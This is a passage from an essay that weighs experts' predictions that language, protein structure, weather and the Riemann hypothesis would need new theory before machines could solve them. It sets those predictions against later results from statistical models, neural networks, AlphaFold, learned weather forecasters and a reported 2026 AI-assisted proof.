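| "the" produces "maison" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| "house" produces "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| "house" produces "maison" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The program has learned that "house" means "maison" without a dictionary or any information about what a house is. The full model also allows for French words that come from no English word, and the later models deal with word order. In 1988, an anonymous reviewer rejected the group's first translation paper with the comment "The crude force of computers is not science."

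This method doesn't solve Bar-Hillel's problem. A table learned from parliamentary debates would link "pen" mainly to the writing tool, and trigrams wouldn't help much, because "toy" is two sentences back.

### From counts to neural networks

Researchers score speech recognition by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, reported remarkable progress over ten years but said that machines still did much worse than people and that even a little noise could cause errors. In 2009 Jelinek himself wrote that both speech recognition and translation were "very far" from solved.

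Neural networks then replaced most of the counting. In 2011 a Microsoft team used one to estimate the sound probabilities and cut the error rate on recorded telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. In 2016 Microsoft reached 5.9% on a standard set of such calls, the rate it measured for professional transcribers. IBM measured careful transcribers at 5.1%, which Microsoft matched in 2017. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings from the web and made far fewer errors with noise and unfamiliar speakers than systems trained on a single collection. Strong accents, people talking over each other and languages with few recordings still cause more errors.

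The usual score for translation was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. A neural translator turns the whole source sentence into lists of numbers and writes the translation one word at a time. It learns from the same kind of sentence pairs that IBM used, but its designers don't program it to build a table of word meanings.

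| English to French, 2014 test set | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Best statistical system, 2014 | 37.0 |
| Early neural system, 2014 | 34.8 |
| Google's neural system, 2016 | 41.2 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 41.8 |

In 2018 Microsoft announced that its translations of Chinese news into English were as good as human ones. But when Samuel Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to compare whole articles instead of single sentences, the translators preferred the human versions. Many of the machine's mistakes, such as translating one name in two different ways, are noticeable only when the sentences are read together. Bar-Hillel's example also depends on an earlier sentence.

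General-purpose language models have since overtaken most specialised translation systems, although translation was not their main purpose. At the field's main annual competition in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best systems in nine of eleven language pairs. The title of the competition's report still included the words "MT Is Not Solved Yet". Current models correctly interpret the sentence about the box in the pen, and can explain their answer by comparing the sizes of the objects.

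### The Winograd challenge

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed the clearest test of whether language needs knowledge and reasoning. It suggested replacing the Turing test with short questions about pronouns. One question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asks whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random, so a trick such as always picking the nearer noun will be right only half the time.

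Levesque and colleagues meant the questions to be "Google-proof", so that no obvious statistical check on a large body of text would give the answers. Their hardest example came from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it, and the reader must work out who "they" are. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that the statistics of those two verbs could switch the answer. They believed McCarthy's approach of writing down common-sense knowledge in a formal language was the most likely to succeed, but wrote "so be it" if statistical methods worked better.

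Six systems entered the only Winograd schema competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no system beat chance on the original collection until 2018, when one scored 57.1%.

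A simple method beat the test. It replaces "it" with each candidate and uses a language model to compute which sentence is more probable, the one ending "because the trophy is too big" or "because the suitcase is too big". In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google got 63.7% this way. Researchers then gave larger models extra training on similar questions, and scores rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November, compared with about 95% for people. In 2020 GPT-3 got 88.3% with no extra training.

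Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, blamed both the test and the prediction. They were well placed to judge because they included two of the test's designers and the student who built the 72.5% system. The test was too easy in places, since a simple association is enough to answer 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, if the choice is between a fallen tree and a damaged roof, the word "repaired" points to the roof. The test was also too narrow. Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, had warned Davis in 2011 that people would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of question without solving the problem of understanding.

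Kocijan and colleagues wrote that it had been a mistake to assume that a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. They still considered common sense one of AI's major unsolved problems.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed more of the progress to flaws in the test. They argued in 2021 that much of it came from lax scoring, leftover clues and leaks from the training data, and models' scores fell sharply when they corrected for these. Kocijan and colleagues noted that this analysis covered only models with extra training on such questions. GPT-3 had no such training, but its training text included many of the test sentences. OpenAI found that GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the sentences it hadn't seen, so memorization explains only a little of its success.

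Another possibility is that the designers were right that the task takes knowledge, and that language models had acquired some. Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both every day. Hofstadter's explanation may well fit the systems of 2019, but it's hard to believe that today's models have learned only tricks for pronouns.

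### What the experts got wrong

Pierce's claim failed most clearly, because the systems that matched human transcribers in 2016 and 2017 had nothing like a native speaker's intelligence or knowledge of English. He was right that listeners rely on expectation, but a statistical model of word sequences could supply enough of it.

Bar-Hillel was right that translators need to know about the world, and statistical systems without such knowledge failed where he predicted. But he was wrong to think that the encyclopedia was impossible. He assumed that somebody would have to write it, as the Cyc project later tried to do, whereas language models learned a usable one from text. A program now does what he said "no existing or imaginable program" could do. A defender could say that he was never refuted, because he had allowed for machines that learn, but his wording leaves no room for exceptions.

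ALPAC's short-term forecast was sound. Canada began translating weather bulletins by machine in the late 1970s, but useful translation of general text took much longer. Yngve's claim about missing basic knowledge was less accurate. Linguists learned a great deal after 1966, but the systems that succeeded made little use of it, and they succeeded without anyone first finding a theory of meaning.

One of Bar-Hillel's warnings still holds. He disliked proposals for a machine whose output would be smooth but wrong perhaps 5% of the time, because readers would have no way to notice the errors, and he called this low quality in a "misleading and soothing disguise". In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Some of the invented text described violence or medical treatments. A low average error rate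 did not guarantee that the remaining errors would be harmless or easy to spot.

### Does a working model explain language?

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued against statistical models since 1957, and his first argument was a factual claim about what they could do. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are nonsense and ungrammatical. He wrote that because presumably neither had ever occurred in English, any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds.

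That holds for raw word counts, which give both sentences a probability of zero. It doesn't hold for statistical models in general. In 2000 Fernando Pereira, later a co-author of *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, trained a model that sorts words into hidden classes and predicts each word through the class of the one before:

P(w₂|w₁) = Σ P(c|w₁) P(w₂|c)

where the sum runs over the classes c. "Colorless" may never have come before "green", but words like it have come before words like "green". Pereira's model found the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reverse.

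Chomsky's deeper objection applies however well the models perform. He holds that a science of language has to explain why children learn the languages they do, quickly and from limited evidence, and why human languages take only certain forms. His answer is an inborn universal grammar. In 2011 he told an audience at MIT that researchers had adopted a new notion of success, approximating unanalysed data. He said this was not what science had meant by success.

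Peter Norvig of Google replied in an essay the same year. He agreed that a good model can fail to give insight, but argued that much of science is accurate description of facts, and that language has fewer clean rules than Chomsky's approach assumes. One of his examples was the spelling rule "i before e, except after c". In a very large collection of text, he found that "cie" is more than twice as common as "cei". The exception is therefore wrong more often than it's right, and a table of probabilities is more accurate, though harder to remember.

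Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, went further in 2023 and argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach. The models learn to produce complex grammatical sentences without any inborn grammar, which many linguists had thought impossible. He also considers them scientific theories, like computer models of hurricanes or epidemics, whose behaviour nobody can derive on paper.

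The first part of Piantadosi's case is strong as a point about what is possible, but weaker as a point about children, because a child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence and the largest models train on trillions. But in a 2023 competition that limited training to 100 million words, the best entry did about as well on grammar tests as models trained on far more text. The comparison with hurricane models is less convincing, because those models contain equations for air and heat that physicists had tested separately, and no one has identified a counterpart in language models.

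### Languages that people could not learn

In March 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, such programs can't explain why human languages have the forms they do. Unlike most of the dispute, researchers can test this claim. Raising a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, but they can train a network on one.

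In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) made artificial languages by altering English text. At one extreme, they shuffled the words of every sentence at random. Some of the milder languages had rules that depend on counting, which linguists often consider impossible for a human grammar. In one, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural comes four words after the verb. The team trained copies of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on each language and on normal English, and tested them throughout training. The models learned English more efficiently than the altered languages, with a large gap for the shuffled languages and a small one for those with counting rules.

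*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the hard languages were more complex or more random. For example, ten different words can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. If the order is random, even a perfect predictor needs log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8 bits, to identify it, which is 2.2 bits per word. English word order is far more predictable than that. Every learner will find the random language harder, whatever its built-in preferences, so this result is not evidence for or against GPT-2 resembling a human.

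Reversible changes make a fairer test. If one fixed rule rearranges each sentence and another can restore it, the new language contains exactly as much information as English. A perfect predictor would do equally well on whole sentences in both, so any difference must come from the learner. Kallini and colleagues included languages of this kind, and GPT-2 still did better on English, but often by a much smaller margin.

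Later results are mixed. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the test to twelve natural languages. GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than its altered versions, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues tried a wider range of changes the same year and found that GPT-2 mostly learned the possible and impossible versions about equally well. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that networks also learn some languages from their training text that people would never learn from the same input.

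Chomsky's claim of "equal facility" is therefore false in general, though close to right for some of the rules that interest linguists most. GPT-2's biases partly overlap with ours, but nobody has shown that they have the same causes. A bias toward nearby words, which GPT-2's design and training could easily produce, would explain many of the results.

Chomsky's position on explanation is stronger than the experts' predictions about performance. A trained network doesn't by itself explain why human languages are as they are, any more than Deep Blue explained how people play chess. But it can help researchers look for an explanation. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) proposes training models on pairs of languages that differ in a single feature, where one is possible for people and the other isn't, to find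 out which biases in a learner separate them. Linguists could then ask whether children have the same biases.

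## Protein structure and weather: how much theory was inside the success?

Speech recognisers and translation programs succeeded with little help from linguists' theories. Protein structure and weather are harder to classify. In both fields, learned systems now outperform methods built on physics, but scientists used a great deal of older theory to produce the data those systems learned from.

### Levinthal's calculation

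Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded a small enzyme in a test tube and found that it regained its working shape unaided. The order of a protein's amino acids must therefore determine its shape, at least for proteins like this one, so in principle someone could calculate the shape from that order.

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain can't find its shape by trying every possibility. In the usual textbook version of his argument, each of 100 residues can take three positions, so the chain has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A chain that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need about 10^27 years to try them all. The universe is only about 10^10 years old, and real proteins often fold in less than a second.

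People call this Levinthal's paradox, although Levinthal had an answer to it. According to *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, he thought that neighbouring residues quickly form stable local structures, which guide the rest of the chain. Small differences in energy are enough to guide it. Suppose that putting a residue in either wrong position raises its energy by 2kT, where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. Each residue is then in the right position 1/(1 + 2e^−2), or 79%, of the time, instead of a third of the time. The chance that all 100 are right at once rises from one in 5 × 10^47 to about one in 25 billion. At ten trillion shapes a second, the chain would find the right shape in a few milliseconds. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* (2026) cites a model of this kind and suggests that "paradox" is an exaggeration.

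Knowing that a chain can fold quickly doesn't reveal its final shape. The obvious way to find that shape was to write down the forces between the atoms and have a computer search for the most stable arrangement. Researchers understood these forces in general but couldn't calculate them precisely enough. In 2011 *LoCo*, a paper on scoring protein models, reported that there was still no accurate way to calculate the energy a protein gains by keeping its oily parts away from water. According to *Starting at Go*, it was evident by about that time that physics alone would not predict structures with atomic accuracy without an advance as revolutionary as quantum computing.

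### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

Marr suspected in 1977 that protein folding had no compact theory. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, the system that eventually predicted structures well, did not contain one. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which is a neural network.

1. The program searches databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein in other organisms and lines them up. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often has to be matched by a mutation in the other, or the protein stops working. Positions that change together are therefore probably close together in space.
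2. It looks for related proteins whose structures are already known, and uses any it finds as rough templates.
3. It builds a table with an entry for every pair of residues, describing how they relate in space, and revises the table and the lined-up sequences together in 48 rounds. The distances have to be consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The network is designed to update each pair by looking at the triangles it forms with other residues.
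4. It treats each residue as a loose, rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them until they form a structure.
5. It feeds the result back through the network several times, and estimates how reliable the position of each residue is.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and then on about 350,000 of the program's own predictions, keeping those it was most confident about. Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, a tiny amount of computation compared with what today's language models use. AlphaFold 2 is therefore a better example of learning from data than of succeeding through massive computation.

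The test was CASP, a competition held every two years. Its organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out but not published. Teams usually have three weeks to reply, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and the organisers choose proteins that are harder than average. The main measure, GDT, is calculated by laying the predicted structure over the real one and averaging the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. If those percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 98, the GDT is 87.

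*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that in 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored an average of 88 on 96 targets. People in the field regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. Leaving out the worst 5% of residues, Jumper and colleagues reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best team's median error on the same measure was 2.8 ångströms.

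### The theory in AlphaFold's design and data

Jumper and colleagues describe their design as a combination of biology and physics. The program depends on the idea that touching residues evolve together, and it works much less well when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. Its designers also built in facts about three-dimensional space. But they did not supply a formula for the energy of a folded protein, which researchers had struggled to find. The network learned to place hydrogen bonds, for example, without any rule for scoring them. A final step used conventional physics to correct impossible bond lengths, but it did not make the structures more accurate.

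Some of the built-in geometry later proved unnecessary. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, has no components designed to handle rotations. It starts from randomly scattered atoms and moves them into place step by step, and it learned from randomly rotated training examples that a rotated protein is still the same protein. It also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, which AlphaFold 2 was not built to do. Jumper and colleagues had credited the built-in geometry with helping their network learn from limited data. As with convolution in computer vision, building theory into the design reduced the need for data.

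The theory behind the data is much harder to do without. Experimenters found most of the structures in the archive by growing crystals of the protein, shining X-rays through them and working backwards from the pattern of spots. This requires an exact theory of how X-rays scatter, which physicists had developed by the 1910s. Jumper and colleagues estimated that the work takes months to years for a single protein. Without the structures of roughly 100,000 different proteins, which experimenters had solved by this and other methods, DeepMind would have had nothing to train on and no way to tell good predictions from bad ones.

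### Predicting the shape and explaining the folding

By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. But in 2022 four structural biologists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Henderson, wrote to Science that the protein-folding problem was "not yet solved". Both judgments are reasonable, because people use "the folding problem" to mean both predicting a protein's final shape and explaining how the chain folds into it.

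There is a theory of the second task, but it is a loose one. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, review an account in which a folded region grows inside the unfolded chain. The boundary between the two is unstable, so it is the obstacle the chain has to overcome, and the area of a boundary grows more slowly than the volume inside it. For a chain of L residues, the folding time comes out at roughly

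exp(c × L^(2/3)) nanoseconds

with c somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. For 100 residues, that is anything from about 50 microseconds to 30 hours. This disposes of Levinthal's 10^27 years, but it doesn't say which part of a particular protein folds first.

Simulation can show how some small proteins fold. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to follow the atoms of twelve small, fast-folding proteins as they folded and unfolded. Larger and slower proteins take far more computing. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, a network that quickly predicts the shapes a protein adopts and how often it adopts each one. They trained it partly on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion, so here too the physics came in through the training data. BioEmu does not show the order in which a chain passes through its shapes. The explanation claim has therefore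 held up for proteins, since predicting millions of structures did not show how most of them form.

AlphaFold is also less dependable on unusual proteins, such as those that switch between two quite different folds. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues found that versions of AlphaFold could produce both folds for about 35% of the switching proteins that were probably in the training data, but for only one of seven that were not. The next year Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill altered an enzyme on the computer so that it should no longer hold its usual partner molecule. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still put the molecule in the same place. The programs seem to have learned less about the forces that hold such molecules in place than about where they usually sit.

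### Weather forecasting from Richardson to the ensemble

In weather forecasting, the theory did come first. The equations for the movement and heating of air date from the 19th century, and in 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using them to calculate the weather. During the First World War, the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand, using the weather of one day in 1910. He calculated that the air pressure over part of Germany would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about 14% of normal pressure, but it had hardly changed.

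Richardson's equations were sound. The trouble was that small errors in the measured winds made them generate huge, fast-moving waves that the real atmosphere doesn't contain. When the meteorologist Peter Lynch repeated the calculation decades later with smoothed starting data, it gave a reasonable result. Richardson would also have run into a second problem if he had carried on. A calculation of this type becomes unstable unless

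Δt ≤ Δx/c

where Δt is the time step, Δx is the distance between grid points and c is the speed of the fastest wave. Richardson's grid points were about 200 kilometres apart and the fast waves travel at about 300 metres a second, so his steps should have been no longer than 11 minutes. He had planned on three hours.

In the late 1940s the American meteorologist Jule Charney derived simpler equations that leave out the fast waves and so allow time steps of up to three hours. In 1950 he, John von Neumann and their colleagues produced the first computer forecasts on a machine called ENIAC, which took about 24 hours to compute a 24-hour forecast. Weather forecasting therefore needed some new theory as well as old theory for a time, but within about twenty years computers were fast enough for forecasters to drop Charney's simplification and go back to equations much closer to Richardson's.

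Forecasts then improved through many small steps. Forecasters used faster computers and finer grids, added satellite data, and found better ways to combine measurements with the model. Small errors in the starting data grow until they make a forecast useless, so forecasters also began to run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and to use the spread as a measure of uncertainty. In a 2015 review in Nature, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet put the gain at about one day per decade, so a five-day forecast is as good as a four-day forecast was ten years earlier. This progress came from scale and incremental improvement, but the forecasts were based on a unifying theory throughout.

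### Forecasts learned from past weather

Learned weather models do not solve the equations. Most train on ERA5, a record of the global atmosphere since 1940 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a reanalysis. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps, so ECMWF runs a physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly corrects it towards the measurements. Suppose the model gives 20°C for some place, with a typical error of 1°, and a satellite reading gives 25°C, with a typical error of 2°. Weighting each by the inverse square of its error gives

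(20/1² + 25/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 21°C

The real procedure does this for millions of linked values at once. The equations carry information from places with instruments to places without them.

A learned model typically predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, and during training it adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference from ERA5. To forecast ten days ahead, it makes 40 of these predictions in a row, each starting from the one before. The programs themselves "don't know anything about physics", as Michigan Public (2025) wrote in a report on hurricane forecasts, but nearly all the data they learned from had passed through a physics model. Most of them also still need a physics-based estimate of the current weather to start from, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction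 models on record breaking heat*.

AI weather models learn the faults of physics models from the data, along with their strengths. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the core of a hurricane, so the data understates the strength of strong storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency for AI models to underestimate storm strength. DeepMind dealt with this by training its hurricane model on expert records of almost 5,000 storms as well as nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data (Google DeepMind, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026). The model can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute, which makes it practical to run 1,000 different forecasts for each storm.

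### Results in 2025 and 2026

ECMWF began issuing machine-learned forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in 2025. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the learned system's errors were 5 to 15% lower for most variables. The learned system also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones much better, though it underestimated their strength.

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes the most careful comparison for hurricanes. Its forecasters look at many models before issuing their own official forecast. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' forecasts and the official ones with what the storms of 2025 did. In the Atlantic, the official forecast of a storm's position was off by an average of 37 kilometres at 12 hours and 300 kilometres at five days. Only DeepMind's model beat the official forecast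 from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and only slightly. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model beat it from two to five days ahead, even though the NHC's average error at five days was a record low of 185 kilometres. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength in the Atlantic.

DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September, the DeepMind model's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% below the NHC's at five days. It again matched the NHC on storm strength, where a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did best. In October, Meszaros (2026) described in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* how conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to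 the Florida Panhandle.

These comparisons probably understate the gain, because the NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's forecasts when they made their own. But the NHC deliberately gives up a little accuracy to keep its forecasts steady from one update to the next, since people have to decide whether to evacuate. Lowry notes that DeepMind's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell changed erratically.

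Google DeepMind estimates that its hurricane model gives about a day more warning than earlier ones, or roughly a decade of progress at the usual rate. The company also admits that nobody fully understands why. The model predicts a storm's strength on a 28-kilometre grid, although forecasters had thought this required very fine detail. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the Nature paper, one referee worried that the paper would give the impression of a "solved problem" and discourage other research. The referee pointed out that rainfall, among other things, still needed work.

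### New theory and old theory

Someone who says a problem needs theory first may mean that it needs a theory nobody has yet, or only that it needs some theory. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting show why the difference matters.

| | AlphaFold 2 | Learned weather models |
|---|---|---|
| Old theory used to produce the data | How X-rays scatter from crystals | Equations for air and heat, statistics of measurement error |
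| Old theory in the design | Three-dimensional geometry, evolution of related proteins | Very little |
| New theory of proteins or weather | None | None |
| Not yet explained | How most chains fold | Why coarse data is enough to predict a storm's strength |

DeepMind's engineers had plenty of new ideas about how to build networks, but nobody had to discover a new law of protein folding or of the atmosphere. People who expected structure prediction to wait for a much better account of the forces were wrong. *Starting at Go* reached a narrower verdict, about prediction from physics alone, which still stands because AlphaFold did not work that way.

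Data did not replace theory either. A rough test is to take the theory out and see what is lost. AlphaFold 3 lost little when its designers dropped much of the built-in geometry. Weather researchers have begun to try something more drastic, which is taking the theory out of the data. In 2024 an ECMWF team described GraphDOP, a network that learns from instrument readings alone, with no reanalysis, and makes useful forecasts up to five days ahead. That suggests that a reanalysis may be a convenient way to prepare the data but not a requirement. Even so, building a satellite and turning its raw signal into a usable measurement both take physics.

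In both fields, the old theory also made it possible to score predictions. Crystallographers and meteorologists could determine what the right answer had been, to a known accuracy, and had been collecting such answers for decades before anyone trained a large network on them. A field without trusted answers would have to produce them first, which might require new theory.

### Weather outside the training record

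A physics model's equations apply to a record-breaking heatwave just as they do to an ordinary day. A learned model is trained only on past weather, so there is reason to doubt its forecasts when conditions are new, and early tests supported that doubt. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Huawei's Pangu-Weather generally predicted typhoon tracks better than physics models but did worse on rare tracks with a sudden turn. In 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested three learned models on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, and ECMWF's physics model did better.

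Two studies from October 2026 dispute what Zhang's result means. The models he tested each give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so their best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 30% chance of 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. The average is 37.8°C, so even a perfect forecaster of this kind would not predict a record. An ensemble can put the chance of a record at 30%. The Brier score for such forecasts is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 on average, compared with 0.30 for never predicting a record.

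Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of land temperatures in 2022 and found that the learned models predicted heat better than the physics model. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45% of record temperatures were higher than any member of ECMWF's physics ensemble had predicted, compared with 9 to 17% for the newer of two DeepMind models. The physics ensemble was too narrow even though it used the right equations. A standard statistical correction reduced its misses to about the same level as DeepMind's, but the corrected forecasts still scored worse overall.

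In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles on the same year and found that, as records were broken by wider margins, the ensembles' advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. They also found that the ranking of single-forecast models can reverse when testers change which dataset they treat as the truth. Their results and those of Wessel and colleagues illustrate this difficulty. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, using ERA5, found that the physics ensemble predicted extreme heat records too often, while Wessel and colleagues, using ECMWF's operational data and an earlier baseline, found that it predicted records too rarely. Wessel and colleagues' main result held when they checked it against weather stations.

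*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 hurricanes. The two in operational use beat the physics ensemble by a larger margin near the storms than worldwide.

A local record may not be very new to a global model, though. A temperature that London has never had may appear in the model's training data for Spain. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues studied the 2024 storm in Dubai, which brought twice as much rain as anything in that region's training data, and found that DeepMind's GraphCast had predicted it eight days ahead. They concluded that GraphCast had learned from similar storms elsewhere, and found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones.

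In a separate study in 2025, Sun's team removed every hurricane of Category 3 or above from the training data of a model called FourCastNet, retrained it, and tested it on Category 5 storms. The retrained model couldn't forecast them accurately. When the team removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model kept some skill there. The model trained without any strong hurricanes forecast global weather about as accurately as one trained on all the data, so the usual overall scores would not have revealed the difference.

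## The Riemann hypothesis and other mathematics solved with AI

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. A proof covers every case, including those nobody has looked at, whereas a weather model can score well on average and still fail on storms stronger than any in its training data.

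The proof is the clearest recent test of a claim that a problem needs a unifying theory, because experts had said beforehand what a solution would take, and a computer can check that the solution is right. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, for three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss it as a problem that happened to suit AI, as they could with the other famous problems AI had already solved in 2026.

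### What the hypothesis states

Pick a number s, and add up 1/n^s over all the whole numbers n. The total is the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2, the zeta function equals π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler noticed that multiplying 1/(1 − p^(−s)) over all primes p gives the same value as the zeta function at s. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The zeta function therefore carries information about the primes.

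Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and so marks a point on a plane. The sum settles on a total only where the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to the rest of the plane, apart from the point s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line.

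The positions of the zeros control how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula estimates that there are 37,607,950,281 primes below a trillion, which is 38,263 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error there can't exceed about 1.1 million, and the error in estimating the number of primes below x can't grow much faster than √x. A zero with a real part of 3/4 would make the error grow almost as fast as x^(3/4) for some large values of x.

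Computers had checked about 12 trillion zeros without finding one off the line, but number theorists had a good reason not to accept that as enough. The formula above gives too high an estimate for every large number anyone has tested, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. This probably first happens near 10^316.

### What people expected

Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that in March 2026 Terence Tao thought solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either new mathematics or a link between fields that nobody had linked before. In October, five weeks before Alpöge released the proof, Tao told a podcast that the hypothesis was still beyond current AI systems. He guessed that people working with AI might make more progress on it in about 2050.

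Some mathematicians had a geometric theory in mind for proving the Riemann hypothesis. A version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system was proved using geometry in the 1940s, and Alain Connes and others have spent decades looking for a geometry in which the same proof would work for ordinary whole numbers.

Forecasters were also far off. Just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so forecasters probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. Claude itself, when asked about a 40-day window, put the chance of success at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

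Earlier results had suggested that the problem was becoming more tractable. In August, Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of slightly over 5/12. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, then proved a bound of the same size with methods from two older papers, and asked whether somebody could have combined those methods 26 years earlier. If so, that step required no new theory, only someone who thought to combine them.

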